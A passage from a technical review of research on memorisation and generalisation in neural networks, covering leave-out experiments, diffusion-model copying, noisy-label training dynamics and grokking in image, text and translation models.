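Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. This is much better evidence for the long-tail theory than the removal of a third of ImageNet, since the loss falls almost entirely on images that resemble the missing ones. However, Feldman and Zhang selected the pairs using the same test set on which they measured accuracy, so removing these images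 would probably reduce accuracy less on a new test set.

Some of the pairs are also artefacts of how people assembled the datasets. Feldman and Zhang report that pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found 891 CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set. A standard network misclassified 2.9% of these images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. Memorisation improves the benchmark score by helping the network recognise second copies of photographs, but this is little evidence that it helps with new ones.

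Duplicates are unlikely to explain the whole effect. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, where the pairs mostly show similar objects in different photographs. Also, if nearly all of the 888 affected CIFAR-100 images had been duplicates, accuracy on them after training on the full dataset would probably have been close to 97%, but it was 72%. Repeating the removal test on a version of CIFAR-100 without duplicates would show how much of the 2.5 points remains.

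The counts also depend on the thresholds. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) also uses 0.25 for memorisation and calls the value "rather arbitrary", although its main trends held at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. It found that memorisation scores rise with the number of classes. This would be expected from the definition, because a network is less likely to guess the label of an image it has not trained on when there are more labels. The 32% figure for ImageNet is therefore partly due to its 1,000 categories. The influence threshold seems reasonably reliable, since two separate groups of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other.

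### Retraining only the last layer

Thousands of training runs take a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one ResNet50 on the full training set and recorded the output of its second-to-last layer for every image. For each of 4,000 random subsets, they then trained only a new last layer on the recorded outputs. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. It also found 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but in most of them the images did not look alike.

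Lack of capacity is probably not the reason, since the last layer had more than 200,000 weights. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation is present before the last layer. The lower layers had learned to represent each memorised image much like other images of its class, so a last layer that had never trained on the image could still label it correctly.

The lower layers had trained on every image, including those that the last layer did not see. As a result, the new last layers reached 75.8% on the test set, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%, while full networks trained on 70% of the images reached only 72.3%. The experiment shows that a network can remember an image's label without its last layer having trained on that image, which counts against the version of order in depth in which the last layer alone stores the exceptions. It does not show which of the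 lower layers are responsible, or whether a last layer would memorise more if the layers below it had not already done so. Several late layers could still store the exceptions, and layer-by-layer studies of image networks test that possibility more directly.

### Larger networks and less memorisation

Feldman and Zhang found that four network designs memorised similar sets of CIFAR-100 images, and that the sets differed more between designs whose accuracy differed more. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) applied the same estimator to networks of different sizes, with 400 training runs for each. On CIFAR-100, average memorisation rose as ResNets grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly as they grew to 110. The larger networks already fitted every training image, so further improvement could only raise accuracy on images left out of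 training, which lowers the memorisation score. On ImageNet, where even the largest network did not fit every training image, average memorisation kept rising with size.

The averages hide differences between images. If changes smaller than 0.1 are ignored, scores rose with network size for about 30% of CIFAR-100 images, fell for 10%, and rose and then fell for 19%. Most of the rest hardly changed. The images whose scores rose were often mislabelled or had several plausible labels. An image may therefore need memorising in one network but not in a larger one, so the long tail in these experiments depends on the network as well as the data.

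Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. Distillation lowered memorisation and raised test accuracy. When a 110-layer network was distilled into a 32-layer one, 97% of the images whose memorisation fell were from the group with increasing scores. This shows that ordinary training can make a network memorise labels when a network of the same size could be more accurate without memorising them. The result is consistent with the theorem, which compares algorithms with the best possible one and allows a weak learner to improve in other ways.

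A more direct experiment discourages memorisation without changing which images are in the training set. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image an additional random label and added an output layer to predict it. This layer can succeed only if the network's internal representation identifies individual images. They then used a penalty to train the rest of the network to make this prediction impossible.

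On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. Average label memorisation is the gap between training and test accuracy, so the network memorised less. The benefit disappeared when Becker and colleagues trained on only a small part of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, the penalised network could no longer recognise those classes. These last two results agree with the theory that memorisation helps most where examples are scarce.

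On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced test accuracy, which Becker and colleagues attribute to suppressing memorisation in a small dataset. But duplicates between the training and test sets account for part of the drop. Training accuracy also did not change, so the gap between training and test accuracy widened. By Feldman's definition, the network had therefore memorised more labels on average, even though its representation no longer identified individual images. On ImageNet, the penalty improved test accuracy when it acted only on the last layer of the feature extractor, but some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers. When the penalty covered all twelve layers, test accuracy did not improve.

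### Text classification

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, brought the removal test to text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, which dates from 2019, on three tasks:

- deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (6,920 training sentences);
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (10,000 pairs);
- sorting questions and answers from Yahoo into ten topics (10,000 examples).

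Zheng and Jiang estimated their memorisation scores with influence functions instead of retraining. Influence functions estimate, from a single trained model, how its probability for a label would change if training gave that example slightly less weight. Usynin and colleagues point out that these functions rest on mathematical assumptions that deep networks violate. Several studies found that the estimates correlate poorly with true leave-one-out results, and the problem seems to grow with network size and depth. Zheng and Jiang checked their scores by running the removal test on CIFAR-10 images, and saw the same pattern as Feldman and Zhang. This suggests that the ranking identifies valuable examples, but it does not confirm the individual scores.

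The highest-ranked film reviews look like members of a long tail. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative training sentences were positive. The figure was 36% for the most memorised tenth of these sentences and 15% for the least memorised tenth. In one of the top-ranked sentences, the reviewer praises a film's "tremendous promise" and "alluring premise" before complaining that clichés ruin it. Zheng and Jiang traced the score back to individual words and found that it came mainly from the praise, which pointed to the wrong label. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the highest-ranked examples often relied on rare pairs of synonyms, such as "keyboard" and "piano", which occurred together only twice in the training data.

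Removing the most memorised 30% of film-review sentences and retraining reduced accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two tasks showed a difference in the same direction. As with ImageNet, the difference is small, about 13 of the 1,821 film-review test sentences, averaged over five runs. DistilBERT had already learned a great deal about English before the experiment, and Zheng and Jiang trained only its last two layers and the final classifier. The result supports the claim that unusual examples help in fine-tuning, but it does not bear on whether pretraining has to memorise anything.

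### A map of translation examples

Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, retrained translation models with examples left out. They used a million sentence pairs for translation from English into each of German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, and trained 40 models of a standard 2017 design on random halves of the data for 100 epochs. A pair's score is the average probability per token that models trained on the pair give to the target sentence, minus the average for models not trained on it. Scores from the first 20 models correlated at 0.94 with scores from the other 20, so the ranking was fairly stable with far fewer runs than the image experiments used.

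A map then plots each sentence pair's score from models trained on it against its score from models that were not. In one Dutch example, the English sentence mentions "our little adventure up in Alaska", while the translation says only that the speakers were in Alaska. Models trained on this pair gave the translation an average token probability of 0.80 and the others gave it 0.22, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.58. Values this high were rare. Counterfactual memorisation was higher for sentences with rare words, longer sentences and sentences whose words the models had to split into many pieces.

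Completely wrong translations mostly had low scores, because the models failed to learn them even after 100 epochs. In the simple version of Feldman's theory, an algorithm that cannot distinguish useful singletons from useless ones stores them all. In practice, limited training time seems to keep some of the useless ones from being stored, since a model learns a translation with a missing phrase much more easily than one unrelated to its source.

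To find out which pairs helped, Dankers and colleagues removed groups from 55 regions of the English–Dutch map and trained three models for each. They measured translation quality by BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation, and by the probability the model gave the reference. They also measured how often inserting one extra token into a sentence made the model produce an unrelated translation, a failure they call hallucination. Removing pairs with high memorisation generally did the most harm, and removing pairs that models handled about equally well whether or not they had trained on them did the least. The most valuable region differed somewhat by measure.

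It is not obvious why a translation that leaves out an adventure in Alaska would help with other sentences. An English sentence has many acceptable translations, and the choice made in one training pair may not be right for the next. Dankers and colleagues suggest that highly memorised pairs help because they overlap less with other pairs. In a preliminary analysis, these pairs had more unique word sequences, and removing them mainly worsened predictions of improbable tokens. If this is the reason, the pairs help by supplying rare words and phrases. The models may need to store these words and phrases but not the whole translation.

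In a small follow-up, Dankers and colleagues used sentence features to predict memorisation scores for 30 million new English–Dutch pairs and chose training sets from the most useful regions. The largest relative improvement over a random selection was a reduction in hallucination. But when they prompted models with sentences from the models' own training data, highly memorised sentences were more likely than others to trigger a hallucination. A memorised pair can therefore make a model more reliable on new sentences but less reliable on small variations of that pair.

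### News articles and their near-copies

Zhang and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation in language models they trained from scratch, so earlier pretraining could not affect the comparison. The models had about 112 million parameters, and each dataset contained about 2.1 million documents. On RealNews, a collection of news articles, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training articles and 31.1% in new ones, which implies an average counterfactual memorisation of about 0.17. Odd material such as text in capitals, tables and mixtures of languages scored highest, followed by reports of specific events.

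Zhang and colleagues also calculated the influence of each training article on articles in a validation set, which the models never trained on. Most validation articles received almost no influence from any single training article. The exceptions included these four pairs, which the paper uses as illustrations:

| How the two articles are related | Memorisation of the training article | Influence on the validation article |
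|---|---|---|
| The same text at two versions of one web address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| The same report on two websites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two slightly different reports of an ice hockey match | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| Two separate reports of a turkey recall | 0.209 | 0.036 |

These figures roughly indicate *coupling*, the extent to which fitting one example carries over to others in its group. All of the improvement carries over in the first pair, and about 73%, 47% and 17% in the other three. Four examples cannot establish a general rate, but they match the paper's broader finding that strong influence nearly always goes with heavy overlap in wording. Articles with memorisation above 0.4 tended to have less influence than those with more moderate scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these highly memorised articles are low-quality text containing nothing useful for predicting other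 articles.

The case for useful memorisation is therefore weaker here than for images. Feldman and Zhang found many pairs of different photographs in which training on one helped the model classify the other, while the strongest pairs in RealNews are copies of each other. The RealNews study also did not test removing the memorised articles, so it does not estimate how much accuracy the models would lose without them. Some of the memorisation was probably unnecessary, because accuracy on new text started to fall at around the fifth of 60 epochs while memorisation continued to grow. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger models with a better understanding of language would show influence between texts that share facts but not wording. This is plausible, but their models were too small to test it.

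### The cost of larger experiments

Training 400 models, each on a quarter of the data, takes as much computation as 100 full training runs. The ImageNet experiment took the equivalent of 1,400 full runs, or well over half a million GPU-hours at the speeds Feldman and Zhang report. No developer could afford to repeat a frontier model's pretraining that many times.

Some studies use fewer training runs. *Captured by Captions* (2025) examined CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, by comparing two models whose training sets partly overlapped. Pairs with a wrong caption averaged a memorisation score of 0.586, against 0.440 for correct pairs. The larger of two model sizes memorised slightly more overall (0.457 against 0.438). With so few models, averages over many examples can be informative, but the score of any single example will be noisy.

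Other researchers have replaced retraining with measures that need less computation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, estimate memorisation from an example's gradients during training. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the counterfactual definition and proposes such a measure for language models. A high correlation with leave-out scores is not enough to validate these substitutes. Lukasik and colleagues tested two older ones on image networks and found that they missed the main pattern, which is that scores move towards both 0 and 1 as networks get larger.

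*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates average counterfactual memorisation in language models of realistic size without any retraining, though only for groups of passages and not for single ones. It applies difference-in-differences, a method from economics, to the saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. The estimate is how much more a model improves on text it has just trained on than it does, over the same period, on text it has not yet reached. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. Results for the 410-million-parameter model predicted those for the 12-billion-parameter model fairly well, but results for the two smallest models were less predictive.

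*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) also found that memorisation increases with model size. It used a classifier to rank sequences by the risk that a model would memorise them. On every dataset, larger models memorised a larger share of the top 1%.

Where full retraining is possible, it provides unusually direct evidence of cause and effect, because chance alone decides which models train on a given example. However, the comparison uses only the models' answers, so it cannot locate a memory in particular layers. Repeating it during training can give some information about timing. Zhang and colleagues did this for RealNews and found that the scores of about 59% of articles rose at every epoch they checked, while no article's score fell meaningfully. Those models trained on the same articles up to 60 times, whereas a large language model may train on most of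 its text only once.

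## Training curves of image classifiers and diffusion models

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones, then tracked training and validation accuracy during training. On both datasets, validation accuracy peaked while the networks still got many training labels wrong, then fell as training accuracy kept rising.

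This is what we would expect if networks generalise first and memorise second. A network that has learned only what the images of a class have in common will label new images well but miss most of the random labels in its training set. When it later fits those labels, it labels similar new images less accurately. Stephenson and colleagues also found that networks fitted mislabelled pictures late in training.

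Arpit and colleagues also measured how complex the networks' learned functions were. They used the share of validation images for which an invisible change, at most 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, could alter the predicted class. This share grew during training, and grew sharply when the network moved from learning the real pattern to fitting the random labels. In another test, they trained networks for one epoch from 100 random starting points. The networks classified many of the real images correctly almost every time, or incorrectly almost every time. With images made of random pixels, the networks' accuracy varied from image to image no more than chance would produce.

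### Regularisation and the fitting of noise

The regularisers mentioned alongside Feldman's theorem come from the same study, in which Arpit and colleagues tested several of them on CIFAR-10 at many strengths. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, was the most effective at hindering the network from fitting random labels.

Feldman objected that these networks still memorised many true labels, and Feldman and Zhang add that they memorised a significant fraction of the random ones. Arpit and colleagues use "memorisation" informally to mean fitting an entire randomly labelled dataset. By Feldman's definition, however, a network that gets only 50% of wholly random labels right in a ten-class problem has an average label memorisation of about 0.4. So although dropout delays and reduces memorisation, much of it can remain.

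### Why shared patterns come first

Suppose a training set has ten classes and 1,000 of its images show dogs. Researchers change 40% of the labels at random, so 600 dogs keep the true label and about 44 get each of the nine wrong labels. The network gives every class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Under the usual training objective, each image pushes the score of its own label up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label, and pushes the score of every other class down by that class's probability.

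At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. The pushes from the 1,000 images add up on any feature that all the dogs share. The total for "dog" is 600 × 0.9 − 400 × 0.1 = 500, and the total for another class, such as "cat", is 44 × 0.9 − 956 × 0.1 ≈ −56. The network therefore learns to associate the shared features with "dog", despite the 400 wrong labels.

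| | Start of training | Shared signal used up |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "dog" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of each other class | 0.1 | 0.044 |
| Total push on "dog" through shared features | +500 | 0 |
| Total push on each other class through shared features | −56 | 0 |
| Push of one dog labelled "cat" towards "cat" | 0.9 | 0.96 |

The totals reach zero when the probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. The network then answers "dog" for all 1,000 images. Its training accuracy on them is 60%, its true-label accuracy on the noisy examples is 100%, and it labels new dogs correctly. A dog labelled "cat" still pushes hard towards "cat", but the other dogs cancel this push on the shared features. The push on features peculiar to that picture remains, but it comes from one image instead of a thousand. The network therefore fits the noisy examples slowly, and mostly after the total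 push on the shared features has fallen to zero.

If 80% of the labels were changed, 200 dogs would keep the true label and the initial push towards "dog" would fall from 500 to 100. At 90%, each class would receive 100 dogs and there would be no shared signal.

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed agreement of this kind as a general explanation of why networks generalise. An example's gradient describes how changing each weight would affect the error on that example. A small training step reduces the total error roughly in proportion to the squared length of the summed gradients. For m examples with equally long gradients, this squared length is m² times that of a single gradient if they all point the same way, but only m times if they are unrelated. With 1,000 examples, a step would therefore reduce the error 1,000 times as much if the gradients agree as it would if they are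 unrelated.

Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST with 25% to 100% label noise, training a network with one hidden layer for about 170 epochs. The network eventually fitted every training label at every noise level. It learned the correctly labelled digits faster than the noisy ones, but learned the correct ones more slowly as the noise increased. At 25% and 50% noise, the correct examples contributed most of the reduction in error until the network had fitted them, after which the noisy ones contributed more. The direct evidence from gradients is weaker. It comes from samples of 400 examples and 600 weights, and Chatterjee describes the difference in the first ten steps as somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so.

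A later intervention is more convincing. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which random noise replaced half of the images. With ordinary training, the network fitted both halves. They then changed the algorithm to take the median, for each weight, of the gradients from three groups of 256 images instead of their average. The median tends to discard an update that comes from only one group. The network still learned the real images well but did not learn the noise.

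On unaltered ImageNet, the median barely lowered training accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 47.2 to 43.3 points. This gap equals average label memorisation, so the method left most of the memorisation of real images in place, even though it prevented the memorisation of pure noise. One plausible reason is that unusual real images still share some features with other images, so the median does not completely remove their influence.

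Chatterjee and Zielinski also refine the idea of Arpit and colleagues that networks learn some images early because simple patterns explain them. They collected 500,000 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-50 reliably learned early and 500,000 that it learned late. When they trained a network on one picture at a time, it needed no more steps to learn late pictures than early ones. The difference appeared only when the network trained on many together. A network trained only on late pictures labelled 17% of new early pictures correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early ones. How early a network learns a picture therefore seems to depend on how much the picture has in common with the rest of the training set. If so, networks should tend to learn singletons late even when their labels are correct.

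Agreement between gradients explains why networks learn shared features faster, but the difference in speed need not produce separate phases. In Chatterjee and Zielinski's simplest example, a linear model trains on four examples, each with one feature of its own and one feature common to all four. The common feature's weight grows four times as fast, but all the weights start and stop growing at the same time, reaching 0.8 for the common feature and 0.2 for each of the others. The model therefore relies partly on individual features from the first step. If the model has two layers, so that each feature's influence is the product of two weights, the common feature's lead compounds and the individual features matter much less. In the example with dogs, the phases separate because the shared features cannot account for the wrong labels.

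### When image generators start to copy

Researchers have measured the order of generalisation and memorisation most precisely in diffusion models, which many image generators use. Training adds random noise to images and adjusts a network to remove it. The trained network then produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

A large enough diffusion model copies its training images if training continues for long enough. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the function which would generate the true range of images does not minimise the training error. The function that does minimise it can only reproduce training images, and the network needed to represent it grows with the size of the training set. The point at which training stops therefore matters a great deal for a large network.

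Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. On these figures, copying would start before quality levelled off if the training set had fewer than about 330 images.

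Copying still started later in larger training sets when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole set at every step. After a given number of steps, the network had then trained on every image equally often, whatever the size of the set, so the delay was not caused by training on each image less often. Doubling the network's width roughly halved each of the two times.

The errors on training and test images began to diverge some time before the first copies appeared. The time of this divergence was also proportional to the size of the training set. The networks therefore held information about particular faces before they could reproduce any of them, so copies are a late sign of memorisation.

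Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that the training time before copying begins is proportional to the number of training images. Their networks had about 500 million weights and trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. When training ended, the share of copies among generated images ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. If training on the largest set had stopped when copying began, the network would have produced varied images of good quality and no copies.

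Favero and colleagues also ran a test that resembles counterfactual memorisation. They trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces and generated images with both from the same random noise. Early in training, the two networks produced nearly identical faces. Once the networks began copying training images, the faces diverged and each network's output moved closer to its own training set. What the networks had learned before then can therefore have depended only slightly on which faces were in their training sets.

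Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, offer an explanation for the two times. In their theory, a network learns a set of independent patterns in the training data, and each pattern has a number λ, its eigenvalue, that determines how fast this happens. With n training images of d pixels and m noisy versions of each image,

time to learn a pattern ∝ nm / (dλ).

For the broad features of the data, λ is of order nm/d, because all the noisy versions of all the images contribute. The n cancels, so the learning time does not depend on training set size. For the details of individual images, λ is only of order m, and the learning time is of order n/d. This resembles the argument about dogs, in which a thousand images support one pattern and a single image supports another.

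The proof applies to an idealised network that is infinitely wide and whose weights barely move during training. However, Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups of eigenvalues in ordinary image-generating networks. A penalty aimed at the group with small eigenvalues suppressed copying in these networks, which is good evidence that this part of the learning process causes copying.

### Copying in text and in an artificial grammar

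Favero and colleagues repeated their experiment on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a masked diffusion model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden characters in its training passages, and it writes new text by starting with every character hidden. The network had 165 million weights and a design similar to GPT language models. The training sets contained between 64 and 1,024 sequences of 256 characters.

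The model's predictions on unseen text improved at first. It then began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training text, and its predictions on unseen text got worse. The time before copying began was again proportional to the number of training sequences. This shows that the order is not limited to images, but the experiment was tiny. Even the largest training set held only 262,144 characters, about as much as a short novel, so the model had more than 600 weights per character. "Generalisation" here means only that the model got better at predicting hidden characters, which it could do without learning to write coherent sentences.

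Favero and colleagues ran a stricter test with an artificial grammar, which let them check every generated string against the rules. The grammar's lowest-level rules govern neighbouring symbols, and its highest-level rules govern the whole string. For a grammar with three levels, theory predicts that a network needs about 4,096 example strings to learn all the rules. A network trained on 16,384 strings produced new, valid strings well before it copied any, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. Unlike a model that groks, the network trained on 256 strings did not go on to generalise.

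In a grammar with five levels, the network had 1,024 training strings but needed about 10,000 to learn the whole grammar. It learned the lower levels first, as predicted. It never learned the two highest levels, and the strings it generated obeyed their rules only after it began copying training strings. The network therefore generalised first on the rules for which it had enough data. For the others, it could produce correct strings only by memorising, as with a singleton in Feldman's theory.

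### Classes of unequal size

Most of this work treats the training set as uniform, but the long-tail theory is about groups of very different sizes. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to classes that differ in size and in variance, meaning how much the images within a class differ. Variance had the strongest effect. Diffusion models learned high-variance classes first and also memorised them first.

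In the theory, a model takes longer to generalise on a rarer class and starts memorising it sooner, which shortens the useful period between the two. A model can therefore be copying training examples from one class before it has learned another properly, and there may be no single stopping time that suits both.

Nicoletti and colleagues compared the theory with diffusion models trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. Each model trained on 8,000 pictures, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were sneakers and the rest came from one other class. The models began to copy bags, which vary more, before sneakers. As the other class's share increased, its lead over sneakers generally shrank, in line with the prediction that a class is memorised sooner when it is rarer.

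If the trend continues to very small groups, stopping training early to prevent copying would reduce accuracy most on the long tail. The experiments did not test groups that small, since even the rarer class had 2,000 pictures. The theory also describes each class as a single round cloud of points, which leaves out rare subpopulations within a class.

### Repeated passes and contradicted labels

All these experiments involved many passes over a fixed dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues used 512 images per step for their larger training sets, so the 300 steps per training image before copying began amount to about 150,000 passes. The number depends heavily on the setting. When Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, on 8,192 images, training and validation errors diverged after roughly 16 passes. That is still far more than the single pass a language model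 may make over most of its pretraining text.

The theory gives a reason to doubt that the two phases also occur in a single pass. In the analysis by Urfin and colleagues, m corresponds to the number of passes, and the separate group of small eigenvalues does not exist when m = 1. Repetition creates the slow phase, and the size of the training set then determines how late it comes. "Late" also means something different in a single pass, because when a model memorises a passage depends mostly on the passage's position in the data. If a passage occurs only once, halfway through the data, the model cannot store it before that step and has no later chance to train on it.

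Another weakness of the classifier experiments, common to all experiments with noisy examples, is that the changed labels contradict the shared pattern. A correct label on a dog of a rare breed does not contradict it, so the fall in validation accuracy is not evidence that memorising rare, correct examples late in training does harm.

Duplicates could also change the order in which a network generalises and memorises. If the training set contained 100 copies of one picture of a dog labelled "cat", the features peculiar to that picture would receive a total push of 90 towards "cat" from the start, compared with 0.9 for a single copy. Licences, menus and legal notices can recur like this in web text, so a language model may memorise them long before it has finished learning general patterns.

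## Small language models trained under controlled conditions

Like many image classifiers, language models fine-tuned on partly wrong labels generalise first and memorise second, and the gap between the two phases can be longer than in image classifiers. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, to recognise names in news articles. The model labels each word as part of the name of a person, a place, an organisation or something else, or as not part of a name. Before fine-tuning, they randomly changed up to 50% of the labels.

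Training went through three phases. In the first, which Tänzer and colleagues call fitting, performance rose quickly on both the training and validation text. In the settling phase, training and validation performance stayed flat for several epochs; this phase was shorter when there was more noise. In the memorisation phase, the model fitted the noisy labels, so training performance rose again and validation performance fell.

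While the model was settling, it predicted the wrong training labels of noisy words less often than random guessing would. If training stopped at this point, 30% noise lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. After four epochs, the noisy examples still had much larger errors than the clean ones. Splitting the examples into two groups by error size identified the noisy ones with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94% at 10% noise and 98% at 50% noise.

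The settling phase depended on pretraining. When BERT started from random weights, its accuracy on the noisy labels rose throughout training. Pretraining alone was not enough, since an image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 began to memorise noise almost immediately. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later language models of the same kind, also had a settling phase. These language models probably already represent most of what the task needs, so they learn the shared pattern within an epoch or two. The experiment therefore shows the order of generalisation and memorisation when a pretrained model learns a small task, not when a model acquires its general knowledge of language.

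### Rare classes learned early

Flipped labels contradict the rest of the data, so Tänzer and colleagues also tested rare examples with correct labels. They kept only between 5 and 95 of the training sentences that contained a place name. BERT needed about 25 such sentences before it labelled any places correctly in new text, and its performance levelled off at about 100. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 to start.

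With fewer sentences, the model still did about as well on the training sentences and tended to learn them in earlier epochs. It therefore stored rare, correct examples early in training, unlike noisy ones, which it stored later. In Feldman's terms, the coupling was weak, because fitting the few place names the model had seen hardly changed its answers on others in new text.

Tänzer and colleagues built a variant of BERT that averages its internal representations of each class's examples and assigns a new word to the class with the nearest average. With 15 place-name sentences, this variant scored 40 F1 points higher than ordinary BERT, so the sentences did contain useful information. Whether rare examples help therefore depends on how the model uses them, as well as on whether it has stored them. But because the class had 15 sentences, the experiment does not test what a single example contributes.

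### Wrong sums on top of right ones

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch in *Reason to Rote*, so pretraining can't explain the order in which the models generalised and memorised. In one task, a four-layer model learned to add two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. It trained on 40,000 sums, 5% of which had a random wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit. For example, the training answer for 3012 + 2473 might be 7143 instead of 5485.

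Du and colleagues tracked the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000, true-label accuracy was close to 100%, so the model gave 5 as the first digit of 3012 + 2473 even though the training label was always 7. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly. Noise rates of 2% and 10% gave similar results.

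The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" An eight-layer model learned from separate sentences that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen. It had to combine the two facts to give the answer "Helen". Some training questions had a random wrong name as the answer. Here too, the model first gave the correct answers to these questions and later memorised the wrong ones.

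The models continued to perform the general computation after they had memorised the noise. In the addition model, Du and colleagues applied the final output step to the representation one layer before the end, to see what the model would have answered at that point. On noisy sums, it would have given the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

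The model's memorised wrong answers relied partly on the same intermediate results as its correct answers. This was not logically necessary, since the model could have gone directly from the question about Adam to the stored answer without using Drew. But when Du and colleagues erased the information about the intermediate person from the model's representations, the probability of the memorised answer fell substantially, and the probability of correct answers to new questions fell even more.

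In the addition model, memorisation mostly made small changes to existing neurons. For the noisy sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct answer is 7564), the most influential neuron's activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation. The neuron still responded to other sums in broadly the same pattern, but with more noise. When Du and colleagues replaced the activations in the higher layers with those of an earlier checkpoint, the model lost much of its ability to give the memorised wrong answers but could still add new numbers.

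This gives a mechanical reason why models would generalise before they memorise. If a model stores an exception as a correction to a general computation, the computation has to exist first. This also helps explain why a few wrong labels do so little harm to the model's accuracy on new sums. However, the models were tiny and the noise rates low. A model can also store answers before it has any general computation to correct, as Du and colleagues note happens in grokking.

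### Grokking as a race

In grokking, a model generalises long after fitting its training data. Researchers have studied it mostly in small transformers (the network design behind most language models) that learn modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which wraps around to 3.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising the training answers and learning the rule. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes to divide modulo a prime p. Each model trained on half of the p(p − 1) possible questions and was tested on the other half. They measured generalisation time as the number of epochs until a model answered 99% of the test questions correctly. To measure memorisation time, they trained models of the same size on an equally large set of random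 answers, which follow no rule, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%.

For primes from 97 to 139, they fitted two laws:

epochs to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

epochs to memorise ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

P is the number of parameters (weights), and f is the information in the training answers divided by the model's storage capacity. Song and Ye measured this capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. The first law is a power law, in which doubling the model's size roughly halves the time to generalise. The second is exponential, so if doubling the size halves f from 0.4 to 0.2, the time to memorise falls by a factor of about 22. Both times fall as models grow, but memorisation time falls much faster at first, so the two curves cross.

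For p = 113, there are 6,328 training questions. Each answer is one of 115 possible tokens and takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, which gives about 43,300 bits in total. By the capacity estimate, a model with about 55,000 parameters could hold them. The fitted laws then give these times:

| Parameters | f | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 170 | 880 |
| 243,000 | 0.23 | 99 | 99 |
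| 500,000 | 0.11 | 45 | 16 |

The smallest of these models should learn the rule before it could have memorised the answers, and the largest should memorise first. The order switches at about 243,000 parameters, more than four times the size needed to store the answers. A model therefore groks only if it has room to store the answers and also memorises them faster than it learns the rule.

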